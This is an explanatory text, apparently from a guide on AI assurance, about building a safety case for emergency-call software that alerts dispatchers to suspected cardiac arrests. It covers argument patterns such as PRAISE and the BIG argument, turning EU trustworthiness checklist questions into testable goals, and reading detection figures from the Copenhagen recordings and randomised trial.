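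The author also needs to know how people work in practice. Habli and colleagues describe an intensive care unit whose written procedure tells nurses to wait for a prescription before giving a drug by infusion. In an emergency, a nurse may have to start on a doctor's spoken instruction and get the prescription later. Software that required the prescription first would follow the procedure but delay treatment. Dispatchers may have similar workarounds. ASSIST looked for them by studying the people, tasks, tools, organisation, physical surroundings and outside pressures in the call centre. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) found that, of 22 projects in the same York research programme, only ASSIST applied a method for understanding the wider work environment.

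A sensible boundary therefore includes the model, the dispatchers, and the parts of the service that affect how they use alerts, such as protocols, training, staffing and monitoring. Ambulance crews and hospitals can stay outside, since the software doesn't change what they do. The case should still record the long rural journeys as context, because a patient who waits longer for an ambulance depends more on the bystander.

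With this boundary, the ambulance service is the natural owner of the case, because it controls the protocols and staffing and answers to the public when a call goes wrong. Corti would have to supply the argument and evidence about the model, preferably under a contract, because the ambulance service can't reconstruct how Corti trained it.

### "Acceptably safe" or "trustworthy"

"Acceptably safe" has the longest history as a top-level claim. Health regulators and safety engineers know how to examine it, and it directs attention to specific hazards, such as a missed cardiac arrest. It can also cover some ethical concerns. If the software misses more cardiac arrests among people with a particular accent, that is both a safety problem and a fairness problem.

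It is difficult to decide what "acceptably" means. Sujan and colleagues note that developers and regulators usually negotiate the answer. They propose a more modest aim for a clinical safety case, to make the system's risks explicit. This is useful advice for a research team without the authority to accept a risk on anyone's behalf. But an ambulance service about to switch the software on needs more than a description of the risks, because it has to decide whether they are acceptable.

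"Trustworthy" is a broader term and matches the language of the EU checklist. The Welsh service wanted assurance that the software was sufficiently trustworthy for Wales. A case with this top-level claim could cover privacy, transparency and fairness without having to present each as a hazard.

People use "trustworthy" to mean different things. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) uses it more for a model's performance than for ethics, while the EU's expert group uses it for a broad set of ethical and technical requirements. Even people who share the EU group's definition could disagree about the Copenhagen software, which gave dispatchers no reason for its alerts. The group requires transparency but does not consider explanations of individual outputs necessary, provided that developers are open in other ways. After examining the software, Amann and colleagues concluded that the need for explanations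 has to be assessed separately for each clinical system. An author who used "trustworthy" in the top-level claim would have to define it so fully that readers would learn what was being claimed mostly from the definition.

### Ethical acceptability in the PRAISE pattern

A third candidate is "ethically acceptable", the top-level claim of PRAISE, an argument pattern from Porter and colleagues (an argument pattern is a reusable outline that an author fills in for a particular system). Under their definition, using a system is ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The idea comes from social contract theory, particularly the work of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. "Reasonably" is essential because anyone can object to anything. A group has a reasonable objection if, for example, more powerful parties settled the matter among themselves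 at its expense.

The top-level claim is about the system's use because a claim about use also covers how people built the system. Porter and colleagues argue that a user's good intentions can't make up for unethical development, and that people can misuse even a well-designed system.

PRAISE uses four principles from medical ethics. Beneficence requires the system to benefit the people it affects, and non-maleficence requires it not to cause them unjustified harm. Respect for human autonomy means people keep appropriate control over their decisions, including the ability to intervene when the system goes wrong. Justice requires a fair distribution of the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on autonomy. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the other four by giving people enough information about the system's outputs and the decisions of those who built it to judge the argument.

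In the diagram, the justice goal is directly beneath the top-level claim, and the goals for benefit, harm and autonomy support it. For each of these three, the author makes a table of the affected groups and what each could gain or lose. Comparing the tables can reveal that one group carries the risks while others get the benefits, which a favourable total would hide.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. Passengers get cheaper and more convenient travel, and residents may get cleaner air. Pedestrians face some risk of injury, the cars' cameras record people who never chose to use the service, and taxi drivers may lose their jobs.

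The author first looks for unacceptable combinations of risk and benefit. No group may bear risk without any benefit, and a group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive compensation. If the operator can't fix a problem by changing the cars or how it runs them, the working assumption is that it should not deploy them. The author then asks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for example because disabled people can't use the cars or because poorer residents have to travel further to find affordable transport.

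In the last step, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss the distribution that remains. They repeatedly compare their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. For the robo-taxis, they might agree that the council will publish air-quality data and reconsider the service if air quality falls below a set level, and that the taxi drivers will receive retraining.

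PRAISE would expose a problem with the emergency-call system that an overall accuracy figure could hide. If the software can't process Welsh, callers who speak Welsh would never benefit from an alert, but they could be harmed if dispatchers had come to treat the absence of an alert as reassuring. They would bear a risk without a benefit, so the service would have to add support for Welsh, change how dispatchers handle these calls, or not deploy the software.

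Parts of the pattern lack established methods. Porter and colleagues leave open how to measure the importance of a benefit, how much psychological harm or loss of privacy is tolerable, and when a constraint on autonomy becomes undue. The top-level claim also covers everyone affected, so a reasonable objection from a single overlooked group is enough to defeat it. Some of those affected can't take part in the discussion. A patient in cardiac arrest, for example, can't consent to the software. PRAISE suggests that trustworthy regulators may consent on people's behalf when it isn't feasible to ask them.

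### Letting affected people shape the claims

In PRAISE, researchers choose the principles and the outline of the argument, and affected people help to complete it for a particular system. The Alan Turing Institute's Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance method involves affected people earlier. According to Porter and colleagues, those directly affected determine how a broad principle breaks down into specific claims. The method grew out of *Ethical Assurance*, a 2021 paper by institute researchers Burr and Leslie that proposed extending safety cases to goals such as fairness, sustainability, accountability and explainability.

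Burr and Leslie argue that involving people outside the organisation gives the case moral legitimacy. An organisation that decides alone what counts as fair may produce a well-argued case that the public has no reason to accept. Participation also makes it harder to use ethical language as publicity. They add that many audits and documentation tools come too late, after the developer has made the important choices, while people who help to write the claims at the start of a project can still influence its design.

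In the Welsh example, engineers might define fairness as equal detection rates for calls in English and Welsh. Welsh speakers might agree but add that no caller should have to switch to English to suit the software. Dispatchers might want a claim that managers will not discipline them for reasonably dismissing an alert. ASSIST planned to interview dispatchers, paramedics, managers and other ambulance staff, but not callers, survivors or bereaved families, who would probably have raised different concerns.

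Participation can improve the choice of claims, but even a claim that every group helped to write needs evidence that it is true. If the groups disagree, someone has to decide between them and explain the decision.

### Ethics and safety in one structure

Habli and colleagues try to connect these ethical questions to conventional safety engineering. Their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument has three levels, each supporting the one above it. The top level is an ethics argument based on PRAISE, the middle level is an argument about the safety of the whole system, and the bottom level is an argument about the AI model. "Balanced" means weighing safety against other values, "integrated" means linking the social and technical parts, and "grounded" means using established safety practice.

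The levels let a reader trace a technical requirement back to the harm it is meant to prevent. In one example, a satellite detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. A missed fire can spread, and a false alarm can send crews to the wrong place. Engineers derived a requirement from the first hazard to identify 95 per cent of the active fires that the satellite's instrument picks up. They addressed the second by limiting false alarms to the existing alert service's average of 52 a month. The emergency-call system has the same two hazards, and its author could set requirements for the model by starting from how a missed arrest or a false alert would affect the service.

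This structure makes it hard to treat ethics as an appendix to the engineering, but it also makes the top-level claim depend on the least developed part of the method. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical techniques exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. Even if the evidence about a service's hazards is excellent, the argument above it could remain incomplete.

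### One case or several

An author could avoid that dependence by writing a separate assurance case for each property, and some researchers have proposed argument patterns for fairness or explainability alone. Specialists can then examine the part they understand, and a gap in the evidence about well-being doesn't delay the safety case. Zhou and Chen similarly argue that concentrating on the ethical concerns a system's users raise is more efficient than addressing ethics in general. This approach needs care with emergency-call software, because its users are dispatchers, while many of the people it could harm are callers and patients.

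The main argument for a single case is that properties affect one another. To show that the software works for Welsh speakers, Corti needs recordings of their emergency calls. More recordings would strengthen a separate fairness case but weaken a separate privacy case, and both cases could be convincing without anyone deciding how many recordings to use. Similarly, more sensitive software may detect more cardiac arrests but produce more false alerts, which add to dispatchers' workload.

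A reasonable compromise is one case with a separate branch for each property. GSN supports this with modules, which are self-contained arguments that an author can refer to from elsewhere in the diagram. Both PRAISE and the BIG argument use modules. Specialists can work on their own branches, while the goals above the branches show where someone has to settle a trade-off. If one branch lacks support, so does the top-level claim, but readers can see which branch is the cause.

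### The claim for the emergency-call system

For the Welsh setting, a suitable top-level claim is "Use of the emergency-call system at the dispatch centre is acceptably safe." Regulators know this form, and it is a weaker claim than "ethically acceptable", which would commit the author to showing that nobody affected could reasonably object. The author can still check who bears each risk, as in PRAISE. In the GSN standard's press example, "acceptably safe" was left to be defined in the argument, but the term is better defined at the top when the technology is new and the idea of harm is disputed.

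| Context | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | A stated version of the software, the dispatchers who receive its alerts, and the centre's protocols, training, staffing and monitoring |
| Use | Alerts about suspected cardiac arrests during live calls, with the dispatcher making every decision |
| Setting | One Welsh dispatch centre that takes calls in English and Welsh, including calls from rural areas with long ambulance journeys |
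| People affected | Patients, callers, dispatchers, people waiting on other calls, and people whose recorded calls the developer uses |
| Harm | Death or injury, loss of privacy, unfair treatment, loss of control over decisions, and damage to society or the environment |
| Acceptably safe | The centre has reduced each identified risk of harm as far as is reasonably practicable, and no group of patients or callers is at greater risk than it would be without the software |

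The baseline in the last row is the same dispatch centre working without the software. Dispatchers already miss some arrests, so a requirement to miss none would rule out any system, including the current one. The comparison also prevents the author from using an improvement for most callers to justify a greater risk for a few.

The broad definition of harm brings fairness and societal well-being into the case, but only as things the software must not damage. A claim that the software makes emergency care fairer or society better off would need a separate goal and evidence of improvement.

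## Turning a trustworthiness checklist into goals

The top-level claim for the Welsh dispatch centre covers several kinds of harm, and the author needs goals beneath it for each of them. A published checklist is a convenient source because it collects concerns that have come up with many other AI systems. But its items are questions, so the author has to rewrite them as claims before using them in a GSN diagram.

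### What the EU checklist covers

The EU checklist comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in June 2018 with 52 members from universities, industry and politics. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines that set out the seven requirements and included an early version of the questions. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of this version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, and the group drew on 50 in-depth interviews with companies. It released the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), in July 2020. The final version has 63 questions, according to *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, and many of them have sub-questions.

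The questions on human agency and oversight cover whether people know that an algorithm is involved, whether they might rely on it too much, and whether someone can stop it. Technical robustness and safety is the longest part and covers cyberattacks, accuracy, reliability and fallback plans. The privacy and data governance questions are mostly about personal data and data protection law. The transparency questions cover tracing an output back to the data and model used to produce it, explaining the output to users, and telling them about the system's limits.

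Fairness covers bias, access for disabled people and consultation. A team also has to state which definition of fairness it used and whether it asked the affected communities about that choice. Societal and environmental well-being covers energy use, jobs and skills, and effects on society and democracy. Accountability covers independent audits, ways to report problems, and redress for people the system harms.

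The expert group recommends that a team with mixed expertise answer the questions, and it allows organisations to leave out elements or add their own. Before starting, the team should separately assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, the rights of children and freedom of expression.

### A self-assessment without a pass mark

Organisations use the checklist to assess themselves. A web version, developed by the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork, turns their answers into a score for each requirement and a list of recommendations. In *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) welcomed the tool because it moved the discussion from principles to procedures. Their main objections were that an organisation can't tell what score would be appropriate for it, and that the tool ignores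 risk, treating a system that allocates aircraft seats the same as one that controls the flight. The tool also doesn't explain how each answer affects the score, and even a failed rights assessment leaves the score unchanged. Radclyffe and colleagues added that self-assessment goes against normal auditing practice.

One team ran into this problem with a voice assistant for factories. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports lower scores for human oversight and for societal and environmental well-being, but the assessment tool gave no recommendations for either. The team learned where the assistant was weaker, but not what to improve or whether the scores were acceptable.

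*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) tries to make such assessments less subjective. It represents the requirements and their components as a network and applies PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages, to calculate how trust spreads through it. The resulting number is repeatable, but someone still has to decide what number is good enough.

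Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, object that the checklist's questions stay the same while AI systems change, and that the questions do not distinguish between a system in design and one in use. Terms such as fairness and well-being also have no fixed meaning until someone applies them to a particular field.

The expert group states in its disclaimer that its members do not guarantee that a system assessed with the checklist meets the seven requirements. The checklist's weaknesses matter less in a safety case, where the author uses the questions to find claims and must then support each one with evidence that outsiders can examine.

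### The checklist and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but it describes the checklist's seven requirements as non-binding principles. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act refers to them only in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law.

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set out the requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Much of this overlaps with the checklist. But none of these articles deals mainly with societal and environmental well-being, so a developer who prepares only for the Act may have little evidence about it.

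A system can be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that already needs third-party approval under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026 for the first group and August 2027 for the second. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

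Annex III includes software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, so the emergency-call system would normally count as high-risk in Copenhagen. The Act does not bind the Welsh ambulance service because Wales is outside the EU, but Corti would probably have to prepare much of the same evidence for its European customers.

The Act leaves most technical detail to standards. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a figure. If a developer follows the official European standards, the system is presumed to conform to the Act. These standards were still incomplete in May 2026, and *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) notes that mature, shared methods are still emerging. A safety case author therefore can't take thresholds from either the checklist or the Act. A case that covers every question in the checklist also doesn't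 show that a system complies with the law.

### From question to goal

The author first decides which requirements and questions apply, and gives a reason for each omission. All seven requirements are relevant to the emergency-call system, but some questions are not. One is whether people might mistake the software for a human. Callers can't, because the software never speaks to them. The author would record this in a justification element so that readers can dispute it. A reader might point out that callers still don't know that software is listening, which the author would have to address separately under privacy or transparency.

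Each requirement also needs a place beneath the top-level claim. Five of them match a kind of harm in the claim's context. For instance, human agency and oversight matches loss of control over decisions, and technical robustness and safety matches death or injury. Transparency and accountability don't match any of the listed harms because they mainly help people notice and correct those harms, so their goals belong lower in the diagram. For example, a goal about telling dispatchers how often alerts are false could support the goal that dispatchers stay in control.

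The author then rewrites each question as a claim that could be false. A team that discussed privacy for five minutes could truthfully say it had considered privacy, so a useful goal has to state what the team achieved. For a question that begins with "Could", such as whether low accuracy could have damaging consequences, the answer "yes" identifies a hazard, and the goal is that the service has controlled it.

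Some checklist questions contain several claims, such as one that asks about measures to keep data up to date, of high quality, complete and representative. A set of recordings could be complete but ten years old, so each property should have its own goal. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with the AI Act. It splits the articles on high-risk systems wherever a word such as "shall" or "must" introduces a new obligation, which gives 111 candidate requirements. Removing mere permissions, duties that fall on other bodies, and statements that impose no obligation of their own leaves 87.

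Claims about what the team did also need to be separate from claims about what the system does. Most of the checklist's main questions begin with "Did you", so converting them literally would fill the diagram with claims about the team. These are worth including, since good work is some reason to expect a good result. But training dispatchers not to rely on the alerts doesn't show that they have stopped relying on them. The upper goal should be a claim about the system or the service, with claims about the team's work and test results beneath it.

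The AI Act contains the same mixture. Schnitzer and colleagues classified 40 of the 87 requirements as duties to run a process, 20 as duties to produce documents, and only 27 as directly addressing risks specific to AI. All 18 requirements in the article on risk management concerned process. The four people classifying the requirements agreed least about which ones addressed AI risks, even though they had similar backgrounds and worked for the same organisation. A safety case is therefore likely to include some borderline claims, and it helps to have a colleague check the sorting.

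The following table applies one real question from each part of the checklist to the emergency-call system. It is an illustration and does not come from an actual safety case.

| Requirement | Question in the EU checklist | Claim about the team | Claim about the system or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | "Could the AI system affect human autonomy by generating over-reliance by end-users?" | The team trained dispatchers to question callers fully even when no alert appears | Dispatchers recognise arrests that the software misses as often as they did before the centre installed it |
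| Technical robustness and safety | "Could a low level of accuracy … result in critical, adversarial or damaging consequences?" | The team tested the software on recorded calls | The software raises an alert for at least 90 per cent of confirmed arrests |
| Privacy and data governance | "Did you consider the impact … on the right to privacy …?" | The team assessed the risks to callers' privacy | Only authorised staff can open the call recordings |
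| Transparency | "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" | The team taught dispatchers what an alert means | Dispatchers know roughly how often alerts are false |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | "Did you test for specific target groups or problematic use cases?" | The team tested the software on calls in Welsh | Patients whose callers speak Welsh are at no greater risk than they would be without the software |
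| Societal and environmental well-being | "Could the AI system have a negative impact on society at large or democracy?" | The team listed the people whom the software affects indirectly | False alerts do not make other callers wait longer |
| Accountability | "Did you ensure that the AI system can be audited by independent third parties?" | The developer agreed to give auditors access to its records | An auditor can trace any past alert to the software version and the part of the call that triggered it |

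Whether the claim in the transparency row is true depends on how the principle is rewritten. A more literal version, that the screen tells dispatchers why an alert has appeared, was false in Copenhagen, where the software gave no reasons. An author who chooses the weaker claim in the table should say so and explain why it is enough.

Each goal needs context that defines its terms. "Callers who speak Welsh" could mean people who use Welsh throughout the call or people who switch between Welsh and English, and the software might handle the two groups differently. An alert that appears after the dispatcher has recognised the arrest might or might not count as a detection. The author should settle these points before anyone sees the test results, since a choice made afterwards could favour the software.

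The next step is to remove duplicates. Bias, for instance, appears both in the questions on fairness and in the preliminary rights assessment, and accuracy appears under both robustness and transparency. One goal can support several others, so the author needs to write it only once. Over-reliance, which comes under human agency, and loss of skills, which comes under societal well-being, look similar but should remain separate goals because the problems and their remedies differ. Dispatchers who rely too much on alerts still have the skill to recognise a cardiac arrest but may not use it, while those who have lost the skill can't recognise one even when they try.

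The author also has to record conflicts between goals, because the expert group expects teams to document conflicts between the requirements and explain how they resolved them. For example, an auditor may need a recording of the call to find out why the software raised an alert, but deleting recordings early protects privacy. The author can add a goal above the two that conflict, such as "The centre keeps recordings for as long as audits require and no longer", and attach the reason for the chosen period as a justification.

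Finally, the author argues that the list of goals is complete enough. Answering every question in the checklist doesn't establish this, because the checklist itself omits some topics, such as the effects on competition that Radclyffe and colleagues found missing. The author can compare the goals with the hazards that clinical staff have identified, the groups of people named in the context of the top-level claim, and other published lists. Schnitzer and colleagues, for example, used the AI Act to derive what they call a minimum set of 40 sources of risk, including unrepresentative data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Their list doesn't explicitly include distribution shift, in which a system's inputs start to differ from those it learned from, as when the dispatch centre takes over a district where callers speak another dialect. Since no comparison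 can prove that nothing is missing, the author should write completeness as a goal and let readers attach defeaters to it.

### Three tests for a lowest-level goal

Each goal at the bottom of the diagram needs evidence. Before collecting any, the person writing the safety case should check whether the goal has a valid measure, whether the people judging the case have agreed on a threshold, and whether the data can be obtained.

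A measure has construct validity if it captures the property that the goal describes. The High-Level Expert Group on AI warns that accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, is not the most appropriate measure for every application. Cardiac arrests make up about 1 per cent of emergency calls in Copenhagen, so software that never raised an alert would be about 99 per cent accurate but detect no arrests. The share of confirmed arrests that trigger an alert is a better measure of detection, although it has to be read alongside the number of false alerts.

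*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) drew on 63 publications and found well-developed measures for only one of the seven requirements, fairness. It offers little more than starting points for the other six. Even for fairness, the existence of many measures does not mean that researchers agree on one.

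Applying the three tests to the goals in the illustration gives the following results.

| Goal | Valid measure | Agreed threshold | Obtainable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers recognise arrests that the software misses | Share recognised in simulated calls without an alert | The share before installation | Yes, if the centre tests dispatchers before installing the software |
| The software detects arrests | Share of confirmed arrests that trigger an alert | None until the service and the developer negotiate one | Yes, if hospitals share their records |
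| Only authorised staff can open recordings | Unauthorised attempts that succeed in a security test | None may succeed | Yes |
| Dispatchers know how often alerts are false | Answers to a short quiz | None | Yes |
| Callers' use of Welsh does not put patients at greater risk | Several candidates, none generally accepted | No greater risk than without the software | Very little, because few people report arrests in Welsh |
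| Other callers do not wait longer | Waiting time | The waiting time before installation | Yes |
| Auditors can trace past alerts | Share of a random sample that an auditor can trace | Every alert in the sample | Only if the developer keeps the records and shares them |

Three of the thresholds come from the baseline in the top-level claim, but the author still has to decide how much uncertainty to allow. Each of Copenhagen's roughly 65 dispatchers encounters only 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year, so a comparison using real calls could take a long time to detect a small decline in their performance. Using simulated calls would be quicker, but the author would have to argue that dispatchers behave the same way in simulations.

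The goal about waiting times passes all three tests because it is much narrower than the question of how the software affects society. There is no accepted measure of the software's effect on society at large or on democracy, and stable waiting times would not rule out such an effect. The author can claim that other callers do not wait longer, but should not present this as proof that the software is good for society. If a goal fails any of the tests, the author should leave it undeveloped or replace it with a weaker claim.

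### Published assessments of real systems

Zicari and colleagues assessed the emergency-call system itself against the EU requirements. They examined the version that Copenhagen's emergency service had used since autumn 2020. About 30 people took part, from fields including medicine, law, ethics and computer science. The Copenhagen researchers who had commissioned the software joined the assessment, but the organisers excluded the company that built it because of a possible conflict of interest.

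The team first studied how dispatchers used the software, then asked the experts to describe ethical, technical and legal issues in their own words. Only then did it match each issue to the checklist's seven requirements. This order helps anyone building a safety case, because an issue that fits none of the requirements reveals a gap in the checklist. An author could use the same exercise to test whether a list of goals is complete.

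The assessment produced much material for such a case, including some counter-evidence. About half of the calls that dispatchers identified as cardiac arrests were real arrests, compared with a fifth of the software's alerts. The designers had accepted more false alerts to miss fewer arrests, although they knew that too many would undermine dispatchers' trust and take resources from other patients. The software used a Danish language model and failed on some calls in other languages but handled others, and nobody could explain why. These failures would have been an immediate challenge to a goal that the software works equally well for all callers.

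Zicari and colleagues also describe a design conflict that an author would need to record. An earlier version listened to background noise and raised false alerts when buses passed or someone dragged a chair across the floor. The developers made the software ignore such sounds, but this also removed a useful clue, the gasping that sometimes follows a cardiac arrest. Gasping is a strong sign of cardiac arrest, and callers can mistake it for normal breathing.

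Dispatchers helped design the alert, but callers and patients did not. The Copenhagen researchers reasoned that patients are clinically dead during the call and that callers have no interest in what the dispatcher sees. This is a reasonable argument about screen layout, but callers and former patients could have had views on privacy or on the balance between missed cardiac arrests and false alerts.

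One issue the team matched to transparency was the lack of explanations for alerts. Amann and colleagues report that the assessment identified this as a possible reason dispatchers rarely acted on the alerts. The high number of false alerts is another possible reason, and the two lead to different goals. If dispatchers ignore alerts because most are false, adding explanations may not help. An author would need evidence about which cause matters more before choosing what to claim.

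The result is an assessment rather than an assurance case. The 2021 paper analyses how the system is used, lists issues and matches them to requirements, but leaves verifying the claims to later work. It sets no thresholds in advance and does not link a top-level claim to evidence step by step. Some evidence was also unavailable because the company kept the details of its implementation secret. The software had no CE certification as a medical device, so the team could not rely on a regulator's examination either.

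Other applications of the checklist have similar limits. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* reports that partners in SHAPES, a European project on technology for older people, considered the web tool reliable and easy to use in their pilots. They used it for self-assessment, and it produced scores and recommendations. For health care in general, *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* pairs the requirements with things to demonstrate and examples of evidence. Under human oversight, it lists clear ways for staff to overrule the system, with training materials and displays of uncertainty as evidence. These examples would help an author choose solutions for a GSN diagram, but training materials show what staff were supposed to learn rather than what they do during a call.

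The Alan Turing Institute came closer to converting a questionnaire into an assurance case. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) proposed a method to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*. A project team answers questions about its system and receives an automatic report listing the goals and properties that need attention. The team then sets its goals, acts to build the required properties into the system, and compiles evidence of those actions. The proposal includes a template for the finished case. An author who follows it would still need test results for any goal about how the system behaves, because evidence that a team acted does not show that the action worked.

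Some researchers start from the law instead of the checklist. Matsuno applied GSN to the AI Act in *A GSN-based requirement analysis of the EU AI regulation*, a conference paper that Lee and colleagues cite. The paper covers the regulation, so anyone building a safety case from it would have to add the system, the setting and the evidence.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues automated part of that work with a tool that reads a system's documentation and writes requirements for it. The tool proposes facts about the system, each supported by a quotation, and a person can correct them. Fixed rules then determine the system's risk level under the Act. One AI model writes the requirements, and a second model from a different family checks them. Each requirement cites the relevant passage of the Act and is labelled with the matching EU requirements, so an author could trace a goal back to its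 legal source.

The researchers tried the tool on two open-source systems, one that ranks job applicants and one that analyses medical scans. It generated 250 requirements, and five experts in AI ethics rated a sample of 37. The majority judged nearly all of these correct, complete, clear and specific to the system. The experts agreed that the hiring tool was high-risk but split over the scan software: three considered it high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one could not tell. The documentation left most of the relevant facts unknown, 38 out of 44 for the hiring tool and 39 for the scan software. A safety case author can generate well-worded goals from documents like these, but would have to get much of the context and evidence from the developers and users.

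## Supporting claims about accuracy, robustness and human oversight

Claims about how well the emergency-call system detects cardiac arrests are among the easiest in its safety case to support. A medical registry shows which calls really involved an arrest, and researchers in Copenhagen tested the software twice, first on recordings and then in a randomised trial with dispatchers at work. Someone writing the safety case from the recording results alone would probably have claimed too much.

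### Detection in recorded calls

In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran the software on the emergency calls that Copenhagen's dispatch centre received in 2014, and used the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry to identify the true arrests. They excluded damaged recordings, patients who were obviously dead, arrests that ambulance crews witnessed, and calls in which someone had already started cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). This left 108,607 calls, 918 of them about a cardiac arrest.

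The software flagged 84.1 per cent of arrests (its sensitivity), while the dispatchers who had taken the calls recognised 72.5 per cent. It correctly left 97.3 per cent of other calls unflagged (its specificity), compared with 98.8 per cent for the dispatchers. Its median time to recognise an arrest was 44 seconds, compared with their 54. It flagged 117 arrests that the dispatchers had missed, and missed 10 that they had recognised.

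The researchers used cross-validation, repeatedly training the software on some of the calls and testing it on the rest. Each test therefore used calls the software had not been trained on, but all the calls came from the same service in the same year. The software also produced its result at the end of each recording, whereas a dispatcher needs the alert during the call. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that other languages and organisations would need their own tests.

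On this evidence, the software does not meet one of the earlier example goals, which was to raise an alert for at least 90 per cent of confirmed arrests. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82 to 86 per cent. The developer could make the software more sensitive and accept more false alerts, or the author could lower the target. A target of 80 per cent is defensible because dispatchers alone recognised 72.5 per cent, but the author should set this target and record the reason before anyone tests the software on Welsh calls.

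### Why most alerts are false

A specificity of 97.3 per cent sounds high, but calls about other problems outnumber cardiac arrests by more than a hundred to one. Suppose a centre receives 100,000 calls, of which 850 concern an arrest:

True alerts: 850 × 0.841 ≈ 715

False alerts: 99,150 × (1 − 0.973) ≈ 2,677

Share of alerts that are right: 715 / (715 + 2,677) ≈ 21 per cent

So roughly one alert in five is correct, which agrees with the 20.9 per cent the researchers found. At a centre of Copenhagen's size, with about 130,000 calls a year and 65 dispatchers, the average dispatcher would see about 68 alerts a year, of which about 14 would be real cardiac arrests.

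This share depends on how common arrests are as well as on the software. If only 425 of the 100,000 calls concerned an arrest, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 12 per cent of alerts right. An author should therefore check how often callers to a Welsh centre report arrests before applying the Copenhagen figure of one in five there. To make half of all alerts right in the original example, the developer would have to cut false alerts from 2.7 per cent to about 0.7 per cent of calls that don't concern an arrest, without missing any more arrests.

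### The randomised trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether the alerts helped dispatchers by running the same software on live calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019 (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). Whenever the software flagged a suspected arrest, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. In the intervention group, a conspicuous warning appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore it, but those who accepted it had instructions to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately. In the control group, the system recorded the alert but did not show it.

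The software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847, of which the researchers randomised 5,242. Most of these were false alerts, which the researchers removed along with a few hundred other calls, such as repeat calls about the same incident and calls in which CPR was already under way. That left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests, 318 with a visible alert and 336 without.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests with a visible alert (93.1 per cent) and 304 of the 336 without one (90.5 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Dispatchers began giving CPR instructions in 64.8 per cent of the calls with a visible alert and 61.9 per cent of the others, and this difference was not significant either.

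The trial leaves open the possibility that alerts help. The counts give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in recognition that runs from a loss of about 1.6 percentage points to a gain of about 6.8. The researchers had calculated that they needed 712 arrests to detect a gain of 10 points, roughly the gap between software and dispatchers on the recordings. But a gain of that size was impossible, since the control group already recognised 90.5 per cent of arrests. The control group probably did so well because the trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and many of those are obvious to dispatchers too.

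The researchers also compared the software with the dispatchers on all 169,049 calls, which included 1,110 arrests.

| Measure | Software, 2014 recordings | Dispatchers, 2014 recordings | Software, live calls | Dispatchers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly left unflagged (specificity) | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
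| Suspected arrests that were real | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The software's sensitivity and specificity barely changed over more than four years, which is good evidence of robustness within one service. The dispatchers' figures changed more, but their 2014 figures may be less exact because the researchers had to find false suspicions by searching the dispatch logs for certain words.

If dispatchers had acted on every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent, or about 28 for each additional arrest. This might be acceptable in a city with spare ambulances but might not be in a rural Welsh district, where one false alert could take away the only ambulance nearby.

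### From detection to survival

After the software detects a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher still has to believe the alert and give instructions, the caller has to perform chest compressions, and the patient has to respond to treatment. The Copenhagen trial measured recognition and CPR instructions but did not test whether more patients survived. A claim that the software saves lives would need evidence about every step.

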